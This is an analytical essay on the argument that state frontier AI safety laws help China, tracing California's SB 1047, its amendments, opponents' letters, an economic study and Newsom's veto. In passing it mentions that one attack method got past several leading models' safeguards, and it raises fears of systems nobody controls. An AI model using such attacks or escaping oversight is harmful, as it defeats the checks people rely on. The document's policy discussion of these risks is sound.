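# The Foreign-Rival Argument in US State Fights over Frontier AI Safety Laws

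## What the argument claims and what would make it true

Since 2024, legislators in several US states have tried to regulate the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models. Their bills mostly require a company to write down how it will find and limit catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and to report serious incidents. One objection that opponents raise in nearly every fight is the foreign-rival argument, that regulating American developers helps a foreign competitor, usually China, overtake them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025), a law article about this kind of reasoning, quotes a short version from Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

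People who make the foreign-rival argument usually also claim that developers will leave the state, and that many differing state laws burden developers more than one national law would (the patchwork argument). Speakers often combine these claims. The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, warned that a "patchwork of uncoordinated state laws" would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. But the three claims depend on different facts, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

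### Terms and dates

In these laws, a frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than a set amount of compute, usually 10^26 operations. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform while the model learns from data. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that threshold. Compute is a rough proxy for danger, but a developer can estimate it before training starts. California and Illinois add a revenue threshold of $500 million a year. Frontier developers above it are called large frontier developers and have the heaviest duties.

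A safety framework is a developer's own written plan for finding and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. It typically covers which dangerous abilities the developer tests for, which test results would trigger extra safeguards, and what those safeguards are. The state's role is to require the developer to have a plan and, usually, to publish and follow it.

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so Congress can override a state's AI statute, and a federal agency can sometimes do so using powers Congress gave it. How far the executive branch can preempt state law without Congress is disputed. The privacy group EPIC holds that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). One form of preemption, floor preemption,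 displaces weaker state rules but leaves more protective ones in place. Another, a moratorium, bans states from enforcing or passing AI laws for a set number of years.

The main bills and federal moves, in order:

- August to September 2024: California's legislature passes SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes it on 29 September.
- May to July 2025: The US House passes a ten-year moratorium on 22 May, inside a budget bill. The Senate strips it out on 1 July.
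- June 2025: New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signs in December after negotiating changes.
- September 2025: Newsom signs California's SB 53.
- December 2025: President Trump signs an executive order aimed at state AI laws.
- 2026: Legislators in Utah and Illinois take up frontier bills of their own.
- June 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, propose a three-year federal preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would cover state laws on AI development, as GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports.

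### The foreign-rival argument, premise by premise

For a given state law to hand the lead to China, five things have to hold:

1. The law binds the developers that matter.
2. It slows them.
3. The delay is large relative to the US lead.
4. Chinese developers do not face a comparable brake.
5. The loss outweighs the safety gained.

A reader can mostly tell whether a law binds the developers that matter by comparing the companies at the frontier with its thresholds. A bill that covered university labs and missed the leading companies might be a bad bill, but it would have little effect on the national lead. A law with market-based reach applies to anyone who offers a model in the state, wherever the company is based, so a Chinese developer with customers there would have the same duties on paper. Those duties would be harder to enforce, especially for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters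 anyone can download and run. A state attorney general would have little to act against if the developer had no office, staff or bank account in the United States.

Whether a safety law slows a developer depends on what the developer would have done without it. If a company already tests its models and publishes a safety framework, a statute requiring both adds some legal work and somewhat limits the company's freedom to change those practices. Good evidence that a law slows development would be a launch delayed by weeks because of a specific statutory step, or a large transfer of engineers from research to compliance. Opponents have a serious point about vague duties, because a company that cannot tell what "reasonable" care means may delay a release far longer than the text requires. Identical release schedules before and after a law took effect would be evidence against the opponents'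 claim that it slows developers.

The delay also has to be large relative to the lead. Suppose, for illustration, that American developers are six months ahead and that both countries otherwise advance at the same pace. A one-off delay of two weeks would leave the Americans about five and a half months ahead. A permanent slowdown would accumulate. If a law made US progress 1 percent slower, the lead would shrink by 0.12 months a year and last fifty years. At 10 percent, it would shrink by 1.2 months a year and last five. An opponent who argues that a law would help China by slowing US innovation therefore has to say how large the delay would be and whether it would happen once or keep recurring.

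China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, though many American opponents assume that Chinese developers work unhindered. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, complained in January 2025 that a Biden executive order had hamstrung American companies without anyone asking whether China would do the same, and added, "Obviously not." The Chinese rules require security assessments before public release, and Abiri reports that Baidu held back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months while regulators finished their assessment. But his article also reports that regulators dropped blanket licensing from the final text, that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, and that the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang thinks Beijing's leniency may give its companies a short-term edge. Much of the Chinese regime concerns political content, which makes it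 a poor model for an American safety law, but only the delay it causes matters for this premise.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up to it. To the extent that Chinese companies advance by learning from American models, delaying those models would also slow Chinese progress. This would be supported if Chinese releases trailed American ones by a steady interval, whatever the American pace, and refuted if Chinese companies improved their models by their own methods while American companies waited.

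The deepest disagreement is over the remaining question of how to weigh loss against safety. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" that supplies the strongest case for worrying about even a small delay. On this view, AI systems will eventually do most of the work of AI research themselves. Each generation will then build a better successor faster, the leader's advantage will grow by itself, and whoever crosses that threshold first will gain military superiority that nobody can undo. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. For an opponent who believes this, even a modest chance that a disclosure law would lose the decisive few weeks is enough reason to oppose it.

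People who see AI as a powerful but more ordinary technology, a view that Amadori and colleagues call the "replacement doctrine", have no such reason to worry about a delay of a few weeks. The dominance doctrine can also be used to support safety laws, because many of its adherents think that developers could lose control of such powerful systems. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong, misuse included, at 10 to 25 percent. If the technology is powerful enough to make a two-week lead extremely valuable, then a law that reduces the chance of catastrophe even slightly is very valuable too. The premise therefore depends on both the value of the lead and how much risk the law actually removes. The amount of risk removed gets much less attention in these debates, and supporters of the laws should provide evidence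 that companies following a safety framework catch dangers they would otherwise have missed.

### Leaving the state, and the fifty-state patchwork

Developer flight means AI companies or their staff leaving a state, or companies withholding products from it, because of its laws. For developer flight to be a good reason to oppose a bill, the bill's duties must depend on where a company is located, moving must cost less than complying, and companies must actually move for that reason.

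The statute's text determines whether a developer can escape the law by moving. If the law applies to companies that serve the state's market, moving the headquarters changes nothing, and only giving up the state's customers would remove the duty. The costs are harder to see from outside, but one can compare the price of compliance staff and audits with the price of relocating researchers or abandoning a market of nearly 40 million Californians. The evidence that a law drives companies away would be actual departures and withdrawals, with some way to separate the law's effect from the effects of taxes, housing and electricity. Statements of intent are weak evidence. Abiri cites a survey in which 43 percent of British founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad, but one can infer little from that about how many moved. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,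 suggested in May 2023 that his company might leave the European Union over its AI Act, and took it back within days. Even a sincere warning may be about something other than safety laws. When Anthropic told the federal government in March 2025 that American developers might have to relocate overseas, it was discussing energy supply.

The warning that companies will leave the state also does little to support the fear of China. When a company moves from San Francisco to Austin, California loses it, but it stays in the United States. Its departure would weaken the country against China only if it moved abroad or if the disruption were bad enough to set back its research.

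The patchwork argument is that fifty different state laws could be a heavy burden together even if each is cheap to comply with, because the burden comes from the differences between them. Evidence for it would be a set of laws that frontier developers cannot satisfy with a single safety framework and a single reporting process, for example because the laws have conflicting definitions of an incident, incompatible deadlines, or a test that one state requires and another forbids. If later states copy the first state's text, the second law adds little burden and the tenth almost none. The number of AI bills is very weak evidence for the argument, since most bills never pass and most that pass don't concern frontier models.

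The patchwork argument, even if accepted in full, is a reason to prefer federal rules but not a reason to prefer weak ones. In its 2025 submission to the federal government, OpenAI complained of a patchwork and proposed a "voluntary partnership" with Washington. Google asked for preemption of state laws affecting frontier models and a unified national framework. A binding national standard would address the complaint as well as either company's proposal. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the November 2026 midterm elections will not end the patchwork but could bring such a standard.

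### The case against race rhetoric, and the reply

Scholars were uneasy about talk of an AI race well before the state bills. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that such talk could encourage developers to cut corners on safety, though they granted that it reflected real changes in strategy. Abiri, who teaches at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, gives the fullest critique of using the race to argue against regulation. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should put off safety oversight until it has secured an unassailable lead. He argues that this belief rests on three false assumptions. The first is that a lead would last, when methods, researchers and open models spread within months. The second is that oversight slows developers much, even if legislators design it well. The third is that racing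 without safeguards makes a country more secure. Abiri argues that it makes the country less secure by spreading tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons and, later, systems that nobody controls.

His point about short leads is well supported, but opponents of regulation can use it too. A lead of a few months is worth less than a lead of ten years, as he says, but it is also easier to lose. The dominance doctrine holds that a short lead at the right moment becomes permanent, and past convergence between American and Chinese models cannot rule that out.

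The evidence on slowing is thinner than his confidence suggests, because most of it comes from other industries:

- British financial firms that tested products under a regulator's supervision won authorisation 40 percent faster, and those that completed testing raised 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. Firms that finish such a programme may simply be the better firms.
- The median US review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Companies were already under review, so this shows that funding a regulator can speed it up, and much less about what happens when a legislature adds a new duty.
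- A survey of institutional investors found that 57 percent saw regulatory clarity as the main catalyst for growth. Abiri presents this as early evidence about AI rules, but the investors were talking about digital assets.

He concedes that bad rules do harm, and cites the Dodd-Frank banking law, which raised costs by more than $50 billion a year and fell hardest on small banks. He reasonably concludes that how regulation is designed matters more than whether it exists. Many opponents of a particular bill could agree, since they could think SB 1047, for example, was the wrong form of oversight without wanting to abandon oversight altogether.

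Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, examines who promotes the story of a Chinese sprint to superintelligence and what they gain from it. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he concludes that the narrative "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). An account in Transformer, based on research with him, traces the habit of citing Chinese competition to oppose regulation back to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. OpenAI's 2025 submission mentions China more than 30 times and uses it to support every proposal, including relaxing copyright. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings from 2023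 and 2024 and found that the 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke also argue, in The Wire China, that Beijing is not racing to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. They say China's leaders want to spread AI through the economy and have not launched a crash programme like the Manhattan Project. If they are right, that weakens the frightening version of the foreign-rival argument, in which a Chinese state project seizes permanent dominance. But the argument requires only that Chinese companies' models overtake American ones, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build general intelligence, though on far smaller budgets. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves call some rivalry inevitable for now.

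A commercial interest in an argument does not make it false, which is the best reply to the point about motives. OpenAI would gain from a belief that China is close behind whether or not the belief is true. Critics have backers too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, but that is no reason to reject its reporting. Rendall and colleagues allow that some promoters of the race story probably believe it while others may be inflating the threat. They compare the lobbying with past cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in the outcome exaggerated foreign dangers.

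Despite the reply, this criticism still holds for claims that rest on a company's privileged information. The speaker's motives hardly matter when anyone can check the claim, as with a statute's thresholds, a Chinese model's test scores or the text of Beijing's rules. But outsiders cannot easily check how many weeks a safety test added to a release, or whether a company is seriously planning to leave California. On those points the company is asking legislators to take its word, and they have good reason to ask for its records.

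## California's SB 1047 and its veto, 2024

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Senate passed an early version on 21 May (Foley & Lardner, 2024) by 32 votes to 1 (Pluribus News, *AI ‘doomsday’ bill survives crucial Calif. test*). Much of the opposition came in August, as the bill neared a vote in the Assembly, the legislature's lower house. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 the next day (FastDemocracy). Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. An override would have needed two thirds of each house, which in the Assembly meant 54 votes, six more than the bill had won.

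### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded a compute threshold. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. These harms also included damage on that scale by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

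The main duties followed the life of a model:

- Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down, and write a "safety and security protocol", the bill's term for a safety framework. The protocol had to describe the tests for dangerous abilities and the conditions for a shutdown. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request.
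- Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release the model if an "unreasonable risk" remained.
- Every year, it had to review the protocol and send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. From 2026 it also had to hire an outside auditor.
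- If it learned of a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's parameters, it had 72 hours to tell the attorney general.

Opponents attacked the shutdown duty as a "kill switch". Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that no entrepreneur would build on a system whose developer could turn it off (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). But the final text required a shutdown capability only for training runs and for copies that the developer itself controlled, so it did not cover an open-weight model that another company had downloaded and was running itself. Companies renting access to a model on the developer's own servers would have depended on the developer with or without the bill.

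The attorney general could sue a developer that broke the rules. If the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of compute, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) gave much lower figures of $50,000 and $100,000, but in the final text those were caps for computing-cluster operators and auditors.

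SB 1047 would have held developers to a standard of "reasonable care". A court would have considered the quality of the company's protocol, whether the company followed it, and how it compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models. A company whose practices matched its competitors' would have had a decent defence, though none of these factors was conclusive.

The leading companies had already promised to do much of this work. Brice noted that Google, Meta and OpenAI had made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. The bill would have added auditors, liability and a legal ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The ban would most likely have been the source of any serious delay, because its test was so vague. Neither OpenAI, Lofgren nor the California Chamber of Commerce estimated how long such delays would be.

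### The August amendments

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. They would have created a Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would issue guidance and receive developers' certifications of safety. Anthropic asked for changes that summer, and the Assembly's appropriations committee adopted many of them on 15 August. The main differences, drawn from Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, from Brice and from the final text, were these:

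| | Before August | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Frontier Model Division | Attorney general, with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside an existing agency |
| Developer's standard | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| False statements to the state | Criminal penalties for perjury | Civil penalties |
| Action before any harm | The attorney general could sue for negligence | Civil penalties only after harm or an imminent threat; court orders still available |

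Anthropic (2024) told Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Some supporters thought the changes went too far. One of them, Ari Kagan, co-founder of an AI toolmaker, told CalMatters (2024) that losing the division weakened the bill, though he still wanted it to pass. In another letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats published, California Democrats in Congress told the Assembly's speaker on 19 August that they remained opposed.

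The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) led a coalition of business groups against the bill and gave the amendments little credit. Its *Floor Alert*, sent to legislators on 23 August, called the bill "broken at its core". On 6 September, CalChamber (2024) asked Newsom for a veto in similar terms. Some of its description no longer matched the bill. It objected that developers would be liable for "failing to guarantee" against misuse by third parties, but the standard was now reasonable care. It quoted a clause about customers who intend to "deploy" a covered model on a computing cluster, but the final text said "train". It also complained that critical harms included automated phishing campaigns, but these would have counted only if they caused $500 million of damage or comparably grave harm.

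CalChamber's objection about modified copies was stronger. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care that modified copies of their models posed no unreasonable risk. If a stranger retrained an open-weight model on data about biological weapons, the original developer would have remained responsible unless the stranger spent more than $10 million on the retraining and so became a developer too. It is hard to say what reasonable care means for a model that anyone can alter, so a cautious company might have stopped releasing model weights.

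### What opponents wrote about foreign rivals

Many opponents wrote that the bill would damage America's position in the world, but few explained how. In a June letter on the website of the International Center for Law & Economics (2024), a coalition warned that the bill would "undermine America's global leadership in AI". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener on 2 August that it would weaken the country's global lead in technology. The trade groups SIIA and CTA (2024) wrote to Newsom on 30 August that it would "weaken U.S. national security".

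OpenAI (2024) mentions China by name once in its 21 August letter to Wiener. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote that a clear federal framework would "help the U.S. maintain its competitive advantage against countries like China". He did not write that SB 1047 would let Chinese companies catch up, or explain why the same duties would do less harm if imposed by federal law. His main argument for federal regulation was that federal agencies have the expertise to handle chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and that states would compete with them for the few people who understand the subject. That could be a good reason to prefer federal rules even if the United States had no foreign rival in AI.

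Wiener answered the same day in a press release (copied on Longterm Wiki as *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*). He said that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill". That was nearly true, since Kwon objected to state bodies handling weapons risks but did not call any of the developer's duties unworkable. Wiener read too much into this silence when he took it as an acknowledgement that the core duties were "reasonable and implementable".

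Wiener argued that making companies test for catastrophic abilities could only help national security, and he cited two former defence officials who had endorsed the bill. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who had run the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, called it a "balanced legislative proposal". Andrew Weber had been the assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programs. Their support counts for a lot on whether the bill would reduce the danger from weapons, since that was Weber's field, but for less on whether it would slow American developers in competition with China. Wiener did not address the possible delay in his reply, and OpenAI had given no estimate of it for him to dispute.

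CalChamber's coalition made the foreign-rival argument more directly, without naming China. It wrote that by weakening California's advantage the bill "opens the door for other countries to dominate the future of AI", and that those countries might not follow the same rules. It also said the bill would hamper companies building the technology that could protect Californians from dangerous models developed elsewhere. This last point is a better argument than a bare appeal to national leadership, because if foreign developers are going to build dangerous models anyway, defenders need equally capable ones, and delaying them would reduce safety as well as costing money.

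The argument still holds only if the delay is large, and it leaves out a part of the bill that would have helped against foreign rivals. The bill would have required developers to secure their models against "advanced persistent threats", meaning well-resourced attackers such as state-backed hackers. A rival that steals a finished model gets the result of the training run without paying for it. The leading companies already had strong reasons to guard against theft, so the requirement might have changed little, but it still counts against the argument.

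The coalition also worried that identity checks would drive cloud customers from US-based providers to foreign ones. The checks applied only to customers using enough compute to train a covered model, and there were very few such customers.

Lofgren gave the fullest account of how the bill might hurt the country, and she did not mention China either. She expected developers to stop releasing open models once they were liable for how others used them. Smaller companies would then lose access to advanced models they could not afford to build. She argued that most of the discoveries behind modern AI had come through open research, and concluded that the bill "could have a pernicious impact on U.S. competitiveness". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made a similar case in Fortune. According to CalChamber's summary, she warned of harm to universities, the public sector and "little tech".

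The first step of Lofgren's account is plausible, for the reason CalChamber gave about modified copies. The step from there to national competitiveness is weaker, because foreign developers can also download American open-weight models, so withholding them would deprive competitors too. Lofgren offered no evidence on how the loss would divide between American start-ups and foreign companies.

Opponents and supporters were closer on the patchwork argument. Wiener agreed that Congress should ideally regulate AI safety. According to CalMatters, he told reporters that he probably wouldn't have proposed SB 1047 if it had. CalChamber insisted that the federal government was acting, and pointed to voluntary commitments that the White House had secured from companies and draft guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, both of which companies were free to ignore. Anthropic accepted that national security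 risks might in theory be best handled federally, but doubted that Congress would act in time. That doubt has so far proved justified, since the Obernolte and Trahan proposal came only in June 2026.

### Predictions that companies would leave

Lofgren saw "a real risk" that companies would incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California. She called this "not entirely speculative" and gave one example, Meta's decision that summer to withhold an advanced model from the European Union because of its rules. The example shows that a company will sometimes keep a product out of a foreign market, but not that it will move or keep a product out of its home state, which for Meta was California.

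Other opponents repeated the warning without adding much evidence. In OpenAI's letter, Kwon quoted Lofgren's sentence and predicted that the bill would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". He did not say that OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, would leave. Meta wrote that the bill threatened to make the state unfavourable to AI development, according to ThePrint. Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House repeated her sentence in a letter of 15 August asking Newsom to veto the bill. OpenAI, Lofgren and CalChamber did not name any company that planned to leave.

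Wiener called the prediction of an exodus a "tired argument". He said that the technology industry had predicted the same thing about California's data privacy law and that it had never happened. He also pointed out that SB 1047 applied to any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based. *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to the House Democrats from the bill's backers, called the claim unsubstantiated and cited the Berkeley scholar AnnaLee Saxenian, who did not expect Silicon Valley to go away.

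The privacy law is a useful but imperfect precedent because it did not hold companies responsible for catastrophes. Elon Musk's support for SB 1047 is a better indication, though only one case, because he had threatened to move his companies out of California over other state policies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*.

### The economic study

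CalChamber also publicised a study that appeared to put numbers on the threat. Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), a short slide deck dated 12 August, concludes that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries "will cease operations or will move out of state". CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* passed this on to members along with the main figures:

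- California had 32 of the 50 most promising privately held AI companies on a Forbes list.
- AI start-ups in the San Francisco Bay Area raised $27.4 billion in 2023, or 52.6 percent of the world total.
- One "AI-related" industry employed 111,259 people in the state and paid them $24.0 billion.
- Those workers paid about $1.86 billion in state income tax, if all of them filed as single people.
- State capital gains tax revenue rose from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion in ten years, which Encina and CalChamber both call a 32 percent increase. It is 132 percent.

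These figures measure what California might lose, but not how much of it the bill would drive away. Encina did not survey companies, look at what happened after earlier laws, or estimate how many companies would leave, and it acknowledged that the loss was difficult to quantify. It based its conclusion on published industry statistics and a list of features of the bill that might worry companies.

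The employment and income tax figures are also much too broad. They cover all California workers in an industry category for research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences, excluding nanotechnology and biotechnology. That category includes OpenAI and Anthropic, but also companies that have nothing to do with AI. Only a few developers were training models that cost $100 million.

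Encina had two reasons for thinking that companies would leave. First, it cited Andreessen Horowitz's complaint that nobody could tell which costs, such as researchers' salaries, counted toward the $100 million. The final text clearly counts only compute, at average cloud prices. The second reason was stronger. Researchers had found in 2023 that a single attack method could get past the safeguards of several leading models, so a developer might be unable to affirm that its model posed no unreasonable risk. The bill shifted to a standard of reasonable care three days after the date on Encina's slides, which eased this problem, but a court would still have had to decide how much vulnerability was reasonable.

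CalChamber's own letter of 6 September is hard to reconcile with the study. In it, CalChamber put the risk to the state at "tens of millions of dollars" in future tax revenue, roughly 1 to 5 percent of the $1.86 billion that Encina counted from a single industry. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, but a loss of that size is far smaller than one would expect if substantial portions of the sector left.

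The study also gives little support to the foreign-rival argument, because Encina expected departing companies to stay in the United States. It reasoned that other states already had clusters of AI companies and that moving there would cost less than moving overseas. The industry group Chamber of Progress likewise predicted, in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, that companies would flee and other states would fill the void. CalChamber was vaguer, writing in its veto letter that investment would go to technology hubs "both inside and outside the U.S."

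### Anthropic's view of the burden

Anthropic was one of the few companies the bill would have regulated, so its view of the cost deserves more weight than a trade association's. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he said the company was not certain of this. He thought compliance was feasible and said the amendments had greatly reduced the company's earlier concern about innovation. He did not mention China or companies leaving the state.

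He listed fairly specific benefits. Several leading developers already had safety frameworks, but others had none or were vague about them, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its framework or test results. The bill would have required every covered developer to have a framework and be honest about it. It would also have tied a company's liability to the quality of its framework, giving the company a financial reason to write a good one.

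Amodei still had complaints about the bill. The agency that housed the new board could set binding requirements for auditors, and he feared that poor rules would pull audits away from the central safety questions. He also objected that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm had happened, that the deadline for incident reports was too short, and that the whistleblower protections were open to abuse. He expected these burdens to be manageable if the state used good judgment, and he blamed the bill's supporters for some of the opposition because they had been slow to take collateral burdens seriously.

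This is good evidence against the claim that SB 1047 would have crippled frontier developers, but weaker evidence that the burden would have been light for all of them. Anthropic already had a safety framework and marketed itself on safety, so it had less to change than a competitor without one, and it stood to gain from a law that held competitors to similar practices. Meta released its models' weights and Anthropic did not, so the duty of care over modified copies would have burdened Meta much more. The Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had called an earlier version's requirements "not onerous", but mainly because they would cover so few models. That reasoning is relevant to start-ups, but not to the few companies that would be covered, which are the ones that matter for the national lead.

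### The veto message

The governor explained his veto in a three-page message to the state Senate. Newsom (2024) began by writing that California was home to "32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies". The number matches the Forbes list that Encina cited, though that list ranked promising private companies and so left out Google and Meta. He attributed the state's position to its universities, workforce and intellectual freedom. He did not credit light regulation, warn that companies would leave, or mention China.

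Newsom's central objection was that the bill regulated models by size. He wrote that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", and that a law covering only the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a system and whether the use involved critical decisions or sensitive data. It would apply strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them. He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence, and mentioned the risk of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement".

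The point about small models is fair, but the obvious remedy is to regulate more developers, and anyone who opposed SB 1047 for fear of losing to China would object to that even more. Regulating by use works for an AI system that screens job applicants, because the employer chooses the use and the state can inspect it. If a model might help someone build a biological weapon, this approach works badly, because the person seeking help will not report that use to the state. Newsom also called for adaptability, but did not mention that the bill required a state agency to update the compute thresholds every year.

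Newsom then rejected two of the opponents' broader claims, that there was "no problem here to solve" and that California had no role in regulating AI's implications for national security. OpenAI had mainly argued that such matters belonged to the federal government. Newsom wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, so long as it rested on evidence. He added that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public.

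Wiener complained in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. He also wrote that he would have welcomed this input while there was still time to change the bill. His complaint about inconsistency is only partly right, because a bill can cover the wrong models and also ask too much of the ones it covers. But Newsom did not say which duties were excessive, so his veto message gave legislators little guidance on what liability, audit or shutdown requirements he would accept.

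### What can be inferred about the decision

Newsom sounded more worried about competition when he spoke in public. On 17 September, twelve days before the veto, he discussed the bill at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's conference in San Francisco. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). He spoke of a possible "chilling effect" and said signing the wrong bills over a few years could have "a profound impact" on the state's competitiveness. In remarks quoted by the Los Angeles Times, he also said he felt "a deep sense of responsibility" to address the more extreme concerns about AI, and that this left him in a difficult place.

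So Newsom feared losing ground, and it is reasonable to think that this fear contributed to the veto. But his fear was for California, since "we" most naturally means the state, and Bloomberg understood him that way. California can lose its dominance to Texas or New York as well as to China, and he named no rival in the remarks that the two newspapers quoted. His comments therefore support a version of the developer-flight argument much better than they support the foreign-rival argument.

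Newsom had this worry before opponents sent their letters in August. At a summit in Berkeley in May, he warned that California could end up in "a perilous position" if it over-regulated, according to CalChamber's *2025 Business Issues Privacy and Cybersecurity Artificial Intelligence* (2025). CalChamber quoted the remark back to him when it asked for the veto. The letters may have strengthened his view or given him reasons he could use in public.

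He does seem to have taken reasons from them. CalChamber had written that equating size with risk made the bill "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow", which is close to the main objection in his message. Lofgren had written that she supported rules "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and the same eight words appear in the message's passage about federal guidance. It could be a stock phrase, but it looks as if whoever drafted the message had read her letter. If so, the drafters used her demand for evidence and CalChamber's point about size, but left out her warning about companies leaving and CalChamber's point about other countries. Lofgren praised the veto, citing evidence and federal responsibility, in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024).

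Arguments missing from Newsom's veto message may still have influenced his decision. He was promising to work on another AI safety law, and declaring that such laws drive companies away or help China would have made that harder. He may also have thought an objection about evidence would look better than one about money.

Other influences are just as hard to measure. The bill's sponsors blamed the technology industry's power for the veto. The Los Angeles Times reported that Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in the first half of 2024, on SB 1047 and dozens of other matters. It also reported that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his recall. But Newsom signed a law that year restricting addictive social media feeds for minors, over the objections of groups that represent those companies.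 He said the fate of SB 1047 depended on "who the last person on the call was", which suggests that the decision was close and that several things could have changed it.

Concern for California's competitiveness probably played some part in the veto, but there is no good evidence that concern about China did. Newsom's objection to regulating models by size was not absolute, because a year later he signed SB 53, which also has a compute threshold. Either he had changed his mind, or something else in SB 1047 had troubled him more than he said in writing.

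## California's SB 53, 2025 to 2026

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three experts to advise the state on what to do instead. They were Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly criticised the bill; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley. Their group published its final report on 17 June 2025. Wiener based a second bill, SB 53, on the recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

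### The expert report

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no side on any bill and set out eight principles for legislators. Its one paragraph on competitiveness argued that American technology had succeeded abroad because it was both innovative and safe, and that safety failures "could fundamentally undermine the credibility of U.S. AI offerings" just as other countries were adopting AI.

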